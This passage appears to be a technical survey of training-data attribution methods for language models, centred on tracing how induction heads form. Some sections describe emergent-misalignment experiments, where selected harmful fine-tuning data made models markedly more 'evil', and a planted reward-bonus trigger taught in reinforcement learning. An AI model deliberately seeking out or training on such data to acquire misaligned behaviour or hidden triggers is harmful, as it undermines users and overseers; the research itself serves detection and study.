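| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

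Bae and colleagues removed only 20 examples, one at a time, so the individual retraining correlations are noisy, but the contrast with the PBRF column is still clear. The rank correlations were lower for some networks (0.52 for LeNet), so the estimates sometimes picked out a few large effects better than they ordered all the examples.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than what people usually want to know. This is a good defence of the calculation, but they chose the PBRF because it matches what influence functions compute, so the high correlations don't show that the PBRF is what a researcher wants to know. For an induction head, the PBRF would measure how the existing head responds if the model fits one passage slightly less well, not whether the head would have formed without that passage.

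### Following a change through the run

Unrolled differentiation is closer to the question of what different data would have produced. It changes the weight of an example and calculates how the effect carries through every later step. Suppose the example contributes equally to every step and the curvature in some direction stays at h. Each step adds a new push and multiplies the existing displacement by (1 − ηh), so after K steps the factor applied to the push is

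(1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ) / h

With unlimited training, this approaches 1/h, the factor in the influence function. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, a curvature of 4 gives 0.25, which matches the limit, but a curvature of 0.1 gives 6.3 instead of 10, and a curvature of 0.01 gives 9.5 instead of 100. The influence function assumes the model has converged even along flat directions, which may never happen in a real run.

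*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduces SOURCE, a version of this calculation that takes less compute. Unlike the influence function, unrolling can account for the learning-rate schedule and for when the model saw an example. Following every step exactly takes a great deal of compute, so SOURCE divides training into a few segments. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), it assumes that the gradients and curvature are stationary and independent of each other within each segment. This assumption is likely to fail if an induction head forms in the middle of a segment, so a researcher studying the head should place segment boundaries around its formation.

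TRAK reduces the computation in another way. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to compress it into a much shorter list of numbers, then applies a Gauss–Newton influence formula to the compressed gradients. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) points out that the compressed gradients can be stored and reused for many queries. The full method also averages over several separately trained models, which makes it better suited to describing a training procedure than one particular run. A researcher interested in one head would need to select that head's gradients before compressing them.

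### When only the final model is available

Many people who study a language model have its parameters but no access to its training run. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that these researchers should measure the model's sensitivity to a training example, since they can't measure what the example contributed.

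For their reference measurement, they train the final model a little more on its full training set, do the same with one example left out, and compare the results. Comparing the two runs subtracts the general effect of additional training. They also average over 100 random orderings of the data, because the order can easily have a larger effect than one example.

They show that several gradient methods approximate this measurement. If the researcher ignores curvature, the estimate is the product of the two gradients at the final checkpoint. Including damped curvature gives the influence function plus a correction for models that have not converged. Most methods leave out this correction.

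Wei and colleagues tested eight methods on small networks for tabular data, a ResNet-9 image classifier and a BERT language model fine-tuned to recognise positive and negative reviews. The simple gradient product often matched the results of further training well at first, but less well as training continued. Most methods that used curvature were more stable but never reached the simple product's best scores. Every method matched further training much less closely on the image and text models. The single-model version of TRAK did not approximate further training well. The tests did not measure individual components, but the results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to attribute the behaviour of a large downloaded model.

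Sensitivity can also be very different from contribution. Once a model has a reliable induction head, it predicts repeated passages well, so their gradients may be small. The passages that contributed most to forming the head could then have very little influence on it at the final checkpoint.

### Restricting the formula to one component

Mechanistic Data Attribution (MDA), the method of Chen and colleagues, adapts the influence function to a single component k:

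Iₖ(z, F) = −∇ₖF · Hₖ⁻¹∇ₖℓ(z)

A probe function F, chosen to measure what the component does, replaces the test loss, and both gradients include only the component's parameters. Hₖ is the EK-FAC estimate of the curvature within those parameters. F usually rises as the component gets better, so a positive score marks an example that should strengthen the component.

The calculation multiplies Hₖ⁻¹ by the probe gradient once, then takes the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient. It took about 12 A100 GPU-hours for the 14-million-parameter Pythia model and 384 for OLMo-2-7B, which has about 500 times as many parameters.

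A researcher has to choose three things. A monitoring metric identifies the component and the period when it forms. A parameter subset defines which weights belong to it, and a probe function supplies the gradient. Chen and colleagues suggest these combinations:

| Component | Monitoring metric | Probe function | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | Attention to the token after the earlier occurrence | Direct contribution to the score of the correct copied token | Query, key, value and output weights |
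| Previous-token head | Attention to the preceding token | The same attention, on random sequences | Query and key weights |
| Neuron | Activation on inputs that trigger it | Activation on those inputs | Its input and output weights |
| Learned feature | Activation on inputs that trigger it | Activation, or how well the feature reconstructs the model's activations | Its encoder and decoder weights |

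An attention head's query and key weights determine where it attends, and its value and output weights determine what it copies. A previous-token head is defined by where it attends, so its influence scores leave out the value and output weights. Learned features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once.

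For induction heads, the probe set consists of repeated random blocks of tokens. Chen and colleagues calculate one score for the query and key weights together, one for the value weights and one for the output weights, then add the three. Queries and keys need a shared curvature matrix because attention depends on their product. Adding the scores assumes that interactions between the three groups of weights are negligible.

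To see what kind of example gets a high score, it helps to look at the probe gradient. Consider a simplified probe function, the logarithm of the attention that the current position t gives to the correct earlier position. Its gradient for the query weights W_Q is

W_K × (x_correct − x̄) × xₜᵀ / √d

Here W_K is the matrix of key weights, xₜ is the head's input at the current position, and x_correct is its input at the correct earlier position. x̄ is the average of the inputs, weighted by the head's current attention, and d is the size of its query and key vectors. The gradient points towards changes that make the current token match the correct position better than it matches other positions. Training text containing similar matches, such as local repetitions, will therefore tend to score highly. As the head's attention to the correct position approaches 100 per cent, x̄ approaches x_correct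 and the gradient shrinks to zero. With this probe function, every training example would therefore score zero for these weights if the head were perfect.

### What the restriction leaves out

When the curvature is restricted to one component, Hₖ⁻¹ gives the response of that component's parameters with the rest of the network held fixed. In reality, the other components would change too.

Suppose a is the target component, b is an upstream component, and the Hessian is [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. F depends directly on a alone, with a gradient of (1, 0). A training example with a gradient of (0, 1) pushes only on b, so its restricted score is zero. Its full influence score is +1, because b moves down and a then moves up to compensate. For an example that pushes only on a, the restricted score is −0.5 and the full score is −1. The restriction can therefore miss an effect completely or get its size wrong.

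F will usually also depend directly on upstream components. MDA therefore also misses any improvement in an induction head that comes from changes to the previous-token head's weights. Calculating separate scores for the previous-token head's parameters using the induction head's probe function would measure part of the missing effect, but would still leave out how the two heads adjust to each other.

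MDA also uses the formula when its assumptions are especially doubtful. Chen and colleagues analyse the period when the induction score rises from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5, while the model is still far from any minimum. Bae and colleagues found that non-convergence was the largest source of disagreement between influence estimates and retraining in a small transformer language model, even after ten passes through its data. MDA scores are therefore best read as estimates of how the component would respond locally if an example were given slightly more weight.

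### Using a direction as the target

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, keep the gradients of the whole network but change the target. Their probe function is the activation of a direction v at one layer:

f(x) = v · a(x)

Here a(x) is the list of activations on input x. The direction can come from a linear probe trained to recognise a trait such as sycophancy, or from a sparse autoencoder. Kowal and colleagues chose this target because an ordinary influence function measures the effect on the wording of one answer, and often selects training examples that merely share words with that answer.

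Because the gradient covers every trainable parameter, Concept Influence includes the upstream routes that MDA leaves out. But a direction has no parameters of its own, so the score can't show which component changed. Interpreting the score also depends on whether the direction represents what the researcher thinks it does.

The method is slow, and Kowal and colleagues show how a few approximations turn it into a much simpler score. Write J(x) for the matrix of rates at which the activations respond to each parameter, and ∇ₐℓ(z) for the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature, gives

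−v · J(x)J(z)ᵀ∇ₐℓ(z)

The product J(x)J(z)ᵀ describes how a parameter change caused by the training example carries over to the test input. Replacing this with the identity as well leaves

−v · ∇ₐℓ(z)

This measures whether making the training answer more likely requires the activations to move along v. We can approximate it by comparing the activations on the training answer with those on the model's own answer to the same prompt. The difference along v is a score called projection difference, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues had proposed in their 2025 work on persona vectors. Leaving out the model's own answer gives an even simpler score, the vector filter, which is v · a(z).

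Kowal and colleagues call these scores first-order approximations, but ignoring curvature is only one of the simplifications behind them. The second replacement would be exact if the only trainable parameters were a bias added to the activations at that layer, because every input would then respond to the bias the same way. In a real network, it ignores differences in how inputs share parameters. The vector filter also can't distinguish an example that would teach the model a trait from one the model would already have answered the same way.

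### Tests of Concept Influence

The main tests concerned emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half benign and half harmful. The harmful halves contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematics solutions with mistakes. They ranked the examples with each method, retrained without the highest- or lowest-scoring ones, and had another language model rate from 0 to 100 how evil or sycophantic the answers were.

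Concept Influence separated the data better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets and both traits. Training only on the top 10 to 20 per cent of examples could make a model more evil than training on the whole mixture. On insecure code, the full dataset produced an evil score of about 1, and the selected examples a score roughly ten times as high. The simple activation scores also did well when the harmful data resembled the evaluation questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes.

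Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, about the same as an ordinary influence function (1,161). Projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57. These times exclude estimating the inverse Hessian, so the difference in total time is larger.

The simple scores did better on a more realistic dataset of human conversations, of which about 2 to 3 per cent were toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, but raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5 per cent of the data that the vector filter ranked as safest produced the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8. This was the best result of any method, although the difference is small on a 100-point scale.

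These experiments are good evidence that the scores can help filter fine-tuning data, because the researchers retrained the models and measured their behaviour. The experiments don't show that the activation scores accurately approximate influence. Correlations between Concept Influence and ordinary influence scores were only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets, and Kowal and colleagues suggest that the vector-based and gradient-based methods measure different things. They also report that the top group of examples had nearly 2,000 times more influence under Concept Influence than under the ordinary method, but that ratio isn't meaningful by itself because one score measures a change in an activation and the other a change in loss.

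### Scores that change during training

An influence score describes the model at one set of parameters. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measured how scores change over a run. They used the Bayesian influence function, which avoids inverting the Hessian. Starting from a checkpoint, they sample many nearby parameter settings by taking noisy training steps, with a penalty for moving too far away. The influence of z on F is then

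−Cov(ℓ(θ, z), F(θ))

where Cov is the covariance across the samples. If F is a loss and tends to fall whenever the loss on z falls, extra weight on z should lower it. Near an ordinary minimum, the spread of the samples is proportional to H⁻¹, so this covariance gives the same ranking as the classical formula. It also remains defined when the Hessian has no inverse.

Their theory treats a sudden transition as a shift of probability between two kinds of solution. Let p be the probability of the new solution. The shift adds p(1 − p) × (difference in the loss on z) × (difference in F) to the covariance. If the loss on z falls by 2 between the solutions and F falls by 3, this term is 0.54 when p is 0.1 and 1.5 when p is 0.5. Influence can therefore peak during a transition, especially for examples that the two solutions handle differently. It can also change sign if an example that helped with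 the old solution interferes with the new one.

Both effects appeared in a small network that learned the properties of animals and plants. At first, training on "dog" helped the network learn about "sparrow", because both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to distinguish mammals from birds, training on "dog" increased the loss on "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" produced a similar pattern. Removing an example only when its influence peaked had a larger effect than removing it at other times.

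In Pythia language models, the influence of repeated-pattern tokens on one another began to change at around step 128, grew for about 30,000 steps and then declined. The influence between paired delimiters, such as opening and closing brackets, changed sign early in training. Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model and gave repeated patterns extra weight at different times. The extra weight sped up the formation of induction heads much more when it began as the circuit was starting to form than when it was applied earlier.

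A low score at the final checkpoint is therefore poor evidence that an example played no part in building a circuit. Scores at the beginning and end of a transition can also miss a peak between them. For an induction head, it would be better to calculate MDA scores at several checkpoints before, during and after its formation, using the same probe set each time, and report each score separately. Adding them up could hide an example's role, because an influence of −5 in one stage and +5 in another gives a total of zero. Lee and colleagues raise this as a possible problem for TracIn and SOURCE, but accept that the total may still fairly summarize the overall effect.

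Their theory describes idealised Bayesian learning, and they acknowledge that its connection to ordinary training is unproved. The retraining experiments are stronger evidence that timing affects influence, but the clearest of them use small models.

### Susceptibilities

Susceptibilities apply the same covariance method to a component. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) vary only the weights of one attention head around a trained checkpoint and measure how the overall loss covaries with the loss on a particular token in context. If changes to the head that raise the overall loss also make the token less likely, the susceptibility is negative, and they say that the head "expresses" the token. If such changes make the token more likely, they say that the head "suppresses" it. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) shows that a token's susceptibility is proportional to how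 the head responds when that token is given slightly more weight in the training data.

As in MDA, the rest of the network stays fixed, so the score leaves out upstream changes. The score is based on the overall loss, whereas MDA uses a probe function designed for the head's role. Using the overall loss is useful when a researcher doesn't yet know what the head does.

Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the 16 heads of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. They then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation across tokens. In the second layer, the first combination accounted for 99.14 per cent of the variation and the next two for 0.39 and 0.11 per cent. The analysis still separated the induction heads from heads that predict common sequences of tokens. Most of the variation was therefore shared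 between heads, and the differences in their functions appeared in the very small remainder.

The susceptibilities also had almost no correlation with how much ablating a head changed a token's loss. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure provides new information. It could equally mean that the measure poorly identifies which predictions depend on the head, so the measure needs support from other experiments.

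*Patterning* (2026) provides some of that support. In a small language model, reweighting training examples along the second principal component of the susceptibilities sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit, depending on the direction. Susceptibilities can therefore identify data that affect when a circuit forms, but the intervention reweighted many examples at once, so it doesn't establish the effect of any single example.

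## Tests in which the responsible data are known in advance

Attribution scores are hard to check because nobody knows which passages in a large training set produced a given behaviour. Researchers can get around this by adding examples that teach something the model could not have learned elsewhere. They train on the mixture, run an attribution method, and count how many of the added examples rank near the top. In a looser version of the test, they label existing examples that seem to be responsible, such as sentences that state a fact.

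### Precision and chance

Precision is the share of selected examples that are responsible. If 60 of a method's top 100 examples are planted, its precision is 0.60. Whether this is good depends on the base rate, the share of planted examples in the whole pool, because the precision of a random selection equals the base rate on average.

If 900 of 1,000 training examples are planted, a random 100 will contain about 90 of them, so a method with a precision of 0.91 is hardly better than chance. If only 10 of the 1,000 are planted, a precision of 0.20 in the top ten is 20 times the 0.01 expected by chance.

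A test can be easy even when the responsible examples are rare. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations, so an example picked at random had less than a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe. When they added safe examples that looked like the unsafe ones, such as refusals of harmful requests, the attribution methods did substantially worse. The methods were better at separating two styles of text than at separating harmful from safe answers.

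### Finding the sentences that state a fact

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, introduced the first quantitative test of this kind for facts. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts each one states. They then asked about facts the model had got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and counted a sentence as responsible if it stated the fact.

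The baseline was BM25, a standard text-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It uses no information about the model. The measure was mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is one divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, averaged over the questions. BM25 scored 0.78, while the best version of TracIn scored 0.62, or 0.68 when combined with a comparison of the model's activations.

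TracIn scored only 0.49 with checkpoints from fine-tuning, when the model learned to answer these questions, but 0.62 with checkpoints from the earlier pre-training. This would be odd if TracIn identified where the model learned the facts. It may partly have measured how similar the texts were.

On invented facts, written in several forms to reduce shared wording, TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88, reversing their earlier order. In this test, picking training examples with the same answer as the question gave a precision of 0.30 in the top ten, so a method could do far better than a random draw without finding the right fact.

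Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, questioned whether the texts labelled as stating the facts were the ones responsible for the model's answers. TRAK also scored lower than BM25 on the Wikipedia test, with an MRR of 0.42 against 0.77. But when the researchers removed each method's highest-ranked texts and retrained the model, accuracy on the questions fell by 34 per cent for TRAK and 10 per cent for BM25. Removing the labelled texts lowered it by only 12 per cent.

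A model can answer correctly without having read a sentence that states the answer. If one passage says that a museum is in Lyon and another says that Lyon is in France, the model can infer that the museum is in France. It can also learn from the form of a sentence. Park and colleagues suggest that a passage calling a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" might help a model call a person from Korea "Korean". Some labels may also be wrong, though they doubt that errors alone explain such a large gap.

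Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found the same split in a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, corrects gradients for curvature and scales them to the same length. Among 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding those that state a given fact (MRR 0.59 against 0.37). They then trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten sentences from each method. TrackStar's sentences raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.90 per cent on average, BM25's by 0.41 per cent, and the labelled sentences by 0.52 per cent.

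Many of the passages TrackStar selected from the model's own training text supported a guess without stating the fact. For example, a passage saying that someone was born in Amsterdam makes Dutch a likely native language. Other passages only mentioned the answer, which may have made the model guess it more often. The top passages stated the fact more often when models were larger and trained longer.

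The extra training step favours gradient methods, because the product of two gradients estimates the effect of one more step. It also measures how sensitive the finished model is to a passage, rather than what the passage contributed during training. So these results show that stating a fact is different from influencing the model, but they don't identify the passages from which the model learned the fact.

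Results also depend on the size of the pool. When Chang and colleagues ran TRAK with about 300 distracting sentences per question, its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 0.40, but it fell to 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, looked for the cause of such failures by changing one property of the planted data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 50 invented facts, such as the value that a new function always returns. TRAK recovered about 90 per cent of the responsible documents when each fact had one document, but under 10 per cent when each had 50. EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 per cent. TRAK also fell almost to zero when they added documents that had the same format as the questions but described irrelevant functions. BM25 did well throughout because the function's name appears in both the question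 and the right documents. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that future tests should remove this shortcut.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging over whole documents, when only a few tokens carry the fact. The usual loss makes this worse because each token's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token predicted with 99 per cent confidence therefore contributes only a hundredth of what it would without the factor. They removed the factor and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 responsible documents among 5,000, the plain gradient product recovered 1 per cent of the responsible documents, the chance level, while the version with both changes recovered all of them.

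Removing the factor departs from what the optimiser did, since a confidently predicted token does produce a small gradient, but it partly offsets the way gradients shrink as the model learns. The change also helped on the older Wikipedia data. With it, retraining without TRAK's top documents lowered accuracy by 40 per cent instead of 8. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the drop from 30 per cent to 46. The 8 per cent is far below the 34 per cent Park and colleagues reported for TRAK, so the details of an experiment can matter as much as the choice of method.

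### BehaviorTrace

In all these tests, the researchers wrote or chose the training examples. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates the examples as it trains. Each example, called a rollout, is a response that the model receives a reward for. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) presents BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for checking attribution in this setting.

Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with the code "QZXBT". A short supervised warm-up on ten examples seeded the association. The model then trained for 1,000 steps of GRPO, each with four prompts and four rollouts per prompt. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a large bonus if they contained the code. The rollouts that received the bonus, about 9 per cent of the total, were the planted cause.

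The three training runs differed only in their random seed, but the behaviour appeared in 100, 40 and 70 per cent of the test prompts. In an earlier, very similar setup, Nautiyal had checked that the bonus mattered by retraining without the rewarded rollouts. This reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. There were only 20 test prompts, so the smallest drop is three prompts. That setup gave the bonus throughout training and predates Nautiyal's checks for faulty runs, so its results are only indirect evidence for the planted cause.

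The main comparison used one gradient for each training step, compressed to 65,536 numbers. Three kinds of method compared each step's gradient with a target gradient for producing the code. One control ranked steps by gradient length alone. The "local buffer" method selected rollouts from a recent window of training. The table gives the precision for the three runs in order.

| Ranking method | Precision over all steps | Precision within the trained window |
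|---|---|---|
| Cosine or dot product with the target | 0.404, 0.383, 0.421 | 0.473, 0.451, 0.460 |
| TRAK-style score | 0.399, 0.384, 0.415 | 0.482, 0.458, 0.441 |
| TracInCP | 0.402, 0.392, 0.413 | 0.472, 0.452, 0.452 |
| Gradient length only | 0.422, 0.396, 0.385 | 0.466, 0.465, 0.450 |
| Local buffer | 0, 0, 0 | 0.472, 0.468, 0.432 |
| Random order | 0.087, 0.100, 0.081 | 0.475, 0.476, 0.443 |
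| Chance | 0.094, 0.094, 0.086 | 0.472, 0.468, 0.432 |
| Best possible score | 0.582, 0.572, 0.551 | 0.582, 0.572, 0.551 |

Over all steps, the targeted methods reached more than four times chance, but gradient length alone did as well or better in two of the three runs. Within the trained window (the early steps with a nonzero gradient), every method stayed within about 0.03 of its base rate. The methods therefore identified which steps trained the model, but not which rollouts in those steps taught the behaviour.

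The best possible score is low because all the rollouts in a step share one gradient, so a method can only select whole steps. Suppose four early steps have ten rollouts each, of which 6, 5, 5 and 4 are planted, and 16 later steps have ten rollouts each, none of them planted. Since 20 of the 200 rollouts are planted, random selection has an expected precision of 0.10. The best choice of 20 rollouts is the two steps with the most planted rollouts, which contain 11, for a precision of 0.55. A method that can distinguish early steps from late ones, but not one early step from another, would still score 0.50 on average, five times chance.

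In Nautiyal's runs, the gap between chance and the best possible score within the window was only about 0.11. The experiment shows that step-level scores can't pick out rollouts, but the small gap made any other result unlikely. It doesn't show that gradients of single rollouts lack the information needed to do so.

Gradient length did so well because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between rollouts for the same prompt. The planted bonus created such differences, so the affected steps had larger gradients whatever the bonus rewarded.

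Nautiyal also warns about two mistakes in preparing the gradients. An early implementation recorded only the first 65,536 parameters, which covered about 43 tokens of the vocabulary and left out the code word. The second mistake was to build the target by placing the code word at the start of an artificial reply. That target's cosine similarity with the code word's gradient in real responses was between −0.11 and 0.002, compared with 0.11 to 0.30 for a target built from the code word where it occurred in responses.

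### Fresh rollouts in place of the originals

Nautiyal needed a separate gradient for each rollout to compare them individually. The training logs contained only hashes, which can identify a text but not reproduce it, so Nautiyal generated new responses from the step-100 checkpoint.

None of these responses had been used in an update or earned a bonus, so the test could show only whether gradients separate responses that contain the code from responses to the same prompt that don't. The measure was AUC, the probability that a response with the code ranks above one without it, where 0.5 is chance.

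At this checkpoint, between 82 and 93 per cent of the responses contained the code, so a response without it was unusual for the model. Ranking the responses by how probable the model found them, with no gradient at all, gave an AUC of 0.724 in the third run. The gradient scores ranged from 0.652 to 0.721. Once Nautiyal corrected for this, the results depended on the run:

| Score after the correction | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
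|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient length | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

With a second set of responses from the same checkpoint in run 2, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, and its confidence interval then included chance. Anyone who had drawn only the first set would have reported a success. The usual confidence interval covers only variation within one set, so it would not have revealed this variation between sets.

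Nautiyal regards the match between the code's own gradient and the target built from real responses as a promising lead. It fits Yu and colleagues' finding that a few tokens carry most of the evidence. But both gradients come from the same token in similar contexts, so they should be somewhat similar anyway, and Nautiyal did not use the match to rank rollouts. The study covers only one small model, one training algorithm and one planted token. Searching the original rollouts for "QZXBT" would have found most of the planted ones without any gradients, so the test can expose faults in a method but can't show that the method would be useful for a behaviour with no such marker.

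### Selecting components or compressing the whole gradient

Nautiyal compressed the whole gradient to make the calculation feasible. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, tested whether it is better to keep the gradients of a few components and discard the rest. They used a 1.2-billion-parameter version of OLMo and 988 prompt-answer pairs from its fine-tuning data. A second model paraphrased each example, and the test was to pick out the original from five similarly worded candidates by comparing gradients, where chance accuracy was 0.20.

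The full gradient identified the original 99.3 per cent of the time. In a harder version, OLMo wrote its own answer to the paraphrased prompt, and accuracy fell to 21.8 per cent. Hinterleitner and colleagues then selected weight matrices one at a time, always adding the one that improved accuracy most. The selected matrices reached 99.8 per cent on the paraphrases with less than 5 per cent of the parameters, and about 36 per cent on the model's own answers. Random projections, the kind of compression TRAK uses, preserved the full gradient's similarities almost perfectly but were no better than the full gradient at finding the originals.

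Selection took about 4 hours of computation, while the projections took more than 900. The projections would have taken an estimated 300 hours or more if there had been room to store the gradients. The search chose components by their accuracy on this same task, so the gain needs to be confirmed on examples not used in the search.

Hinterleitner and colleagues call the test a "testable necessary condition". A paraphrase should change the parameters in much the same direction as its original, and a method that can't match the two is unlikely to rank influence correctly. But a match doesn't show that the original caused anything, because a search for shared meaning could also find the original. In the harder version, the example with the matching prompt may not be the right one to find, because OLMo may have learned its answer from other fine-tuning examples or from the 1.3 trillion tokens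 of its pre-training. Low accuracy is therefore only weak evidence against the gradients.

The ranking of components also does not show where the model stores what it learned. On the paraphrases, the gradients of nearly every kind of component, including the embeddings, the MLP layers and most of the attention weights, identified the original more than 97 per cent of the time. A researcher could have named any of these components as the responsible circuit and passed the test. BM25 can pass a similar test without using the network at all. Planting data establishes which examples taught a behaviour but not which heads or neurons carry it out, so even perfect recovery of the planted examples is no evidence that a method has identified the right circuit.

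## Retraining with examples removed, repeated or replaced

Planted data can only test behaviours that a researcher has invented, whereas induction heads develop from ordinary text. The most direct way to test a claim about particular passages is to retrain the model without them and compare the two models. This requires no assumptions about curvature or small steps. If the runs differ only in those passages and an induction head forms later without them, their absence caused the delay.

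### What a fair comparison needs

Two runs on identical data normally produce different models, because the starting parameters and batch order are random. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) removes this variation by fixing both, and its retraining checks resume from a saved optimiser state in the original data order. Deleting a passage from the training file would move every later passage up one place and change nearly every later batch. A researcher can instead mask the passage by leaving it in its batch but discarding its gradient.

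A comparison that uses one seed shows the effect only for that seed. A model with different starting parameters might form the head at a different step or respond differently to the same passages, so a claim about training in general needs several pairs of runs, each pair with its own seed.

Discarding a tenth of the gradients might slow all learning, so a control run should discard the same number at random. A stricter control discards other passages that resemble the removed ones in obvious ways. If an influence method selects repetitive passages, and discarding any equally repetitive passages would have had the same effect, a simple search for repeated text would have worked just as well.

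Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, distinguish two aspects of repetitiveness: how often a token repeats an earlier one (frequency), and how often such a repeat is followed by the same token as before (reliability). If four tokens in a ten-token sequence are repeats, and two of those have the same successor as before, the frequency is 0.4 and the reliability is 0.5. A list that repeats the same names in shuffled order would have high frequency but low reliability, so it would do little to train an induction head.

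### The linear datamodeling score

Retraining without one group of passages tests a single prediction, while the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a standard measure for comparing attribution methods, tests many. The researcher draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and trains a model on each with several seeds. The predicted outcome for each subset is the sum of its examples' attribution scores. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes across subsets, averaged over many test inputs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* uses 100 subsets, so five seeds for each would take 500 training runs.

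Several seeds are needed because random differences between runs can be larger than the effect of the data. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write λ for the variance due to random seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. If ρ is the correlation with the true average outcomes, then using R seeds per subset reduces it to

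ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

This formula applies to ordinary correlation, but noise lowers rank correlation in a similar way. The table gives their median estimates of λ and the share of the true correlation that remains according to the formula.

| Network and data | λ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT, question answering (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
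| GPT-2, Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

With one seed, a perfect method would score only about 0.48 on the photographs. ExPLAIND, TracIn and TRAK achieved correlations of about 0.05 on cats and dogs. Noise of this size could have halved those correlations, but they would still be very low if doubled.

Adding seeds takes a lot of compute, so Vary and colleagues estimated the noise from as few as two seeds per subset and corrected for it. This reproduced the usual five-seed score at the same accuracy with two to five times fewer training runs. They also corrected a bias from using few subsets. On the photographs, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it.

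*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the LDS evaluates scores by adding them up and ignores the size of the effects. A method that overestimated every effect tenfold would get the same LDS. Adding up scores also misses interactions. Suppose a circuit forms only if the data include at least one of passages A1 and A2 and at least one of B1 and B2. Four of the six pairs would produce the circuit. But the four passages are equally important on average, so a method that gave them equal scores would predict the same outcome for every pair. An induction circuit could depend on data in this way if different passages built its two heads.

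### Masking and repeating samples in Pythia

Chen and colleagues used a narrower test for MDA, their influence function for a single component. They asked whether the highest-scoring samples, as a group, affected how the target head developed.

The researchers trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters from scratch. They kept the official settings, seed and data order but saved checkpoints more often. In each model they chose an induction head and a previous-token head and, for each head, scored every training sample from the period when it emerged. They then retrained the model with the top samples masked, or with a second copy of each inserted at a chosen step.

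| Model | Induction head: steps | Samples scored | Samples masked | Previous-token head: steps | Samples scored | Samples masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 100,000 |
| 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 0–1,099 | 1,126,400 | 110,000 |
| 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 0–899 | 921,600 | 80,000 |
| 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 0–699 | 716,800 | 10,000 |

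Every masked set contained less than 10 per cent of the scored samples. The number of inserted copies equalled the number of masked samples, except in the largest model, where it was 100,000 for the induction head and 70,000 for the previous-token head. The 100,000 copies were about 12 per cent of the scored samples, slightly above Chen and colleagues' stated limit of 10 per cent. In the 14M model, the copies for the induction head came at step 900, just before the scored period, and would have filled about 98 batches.

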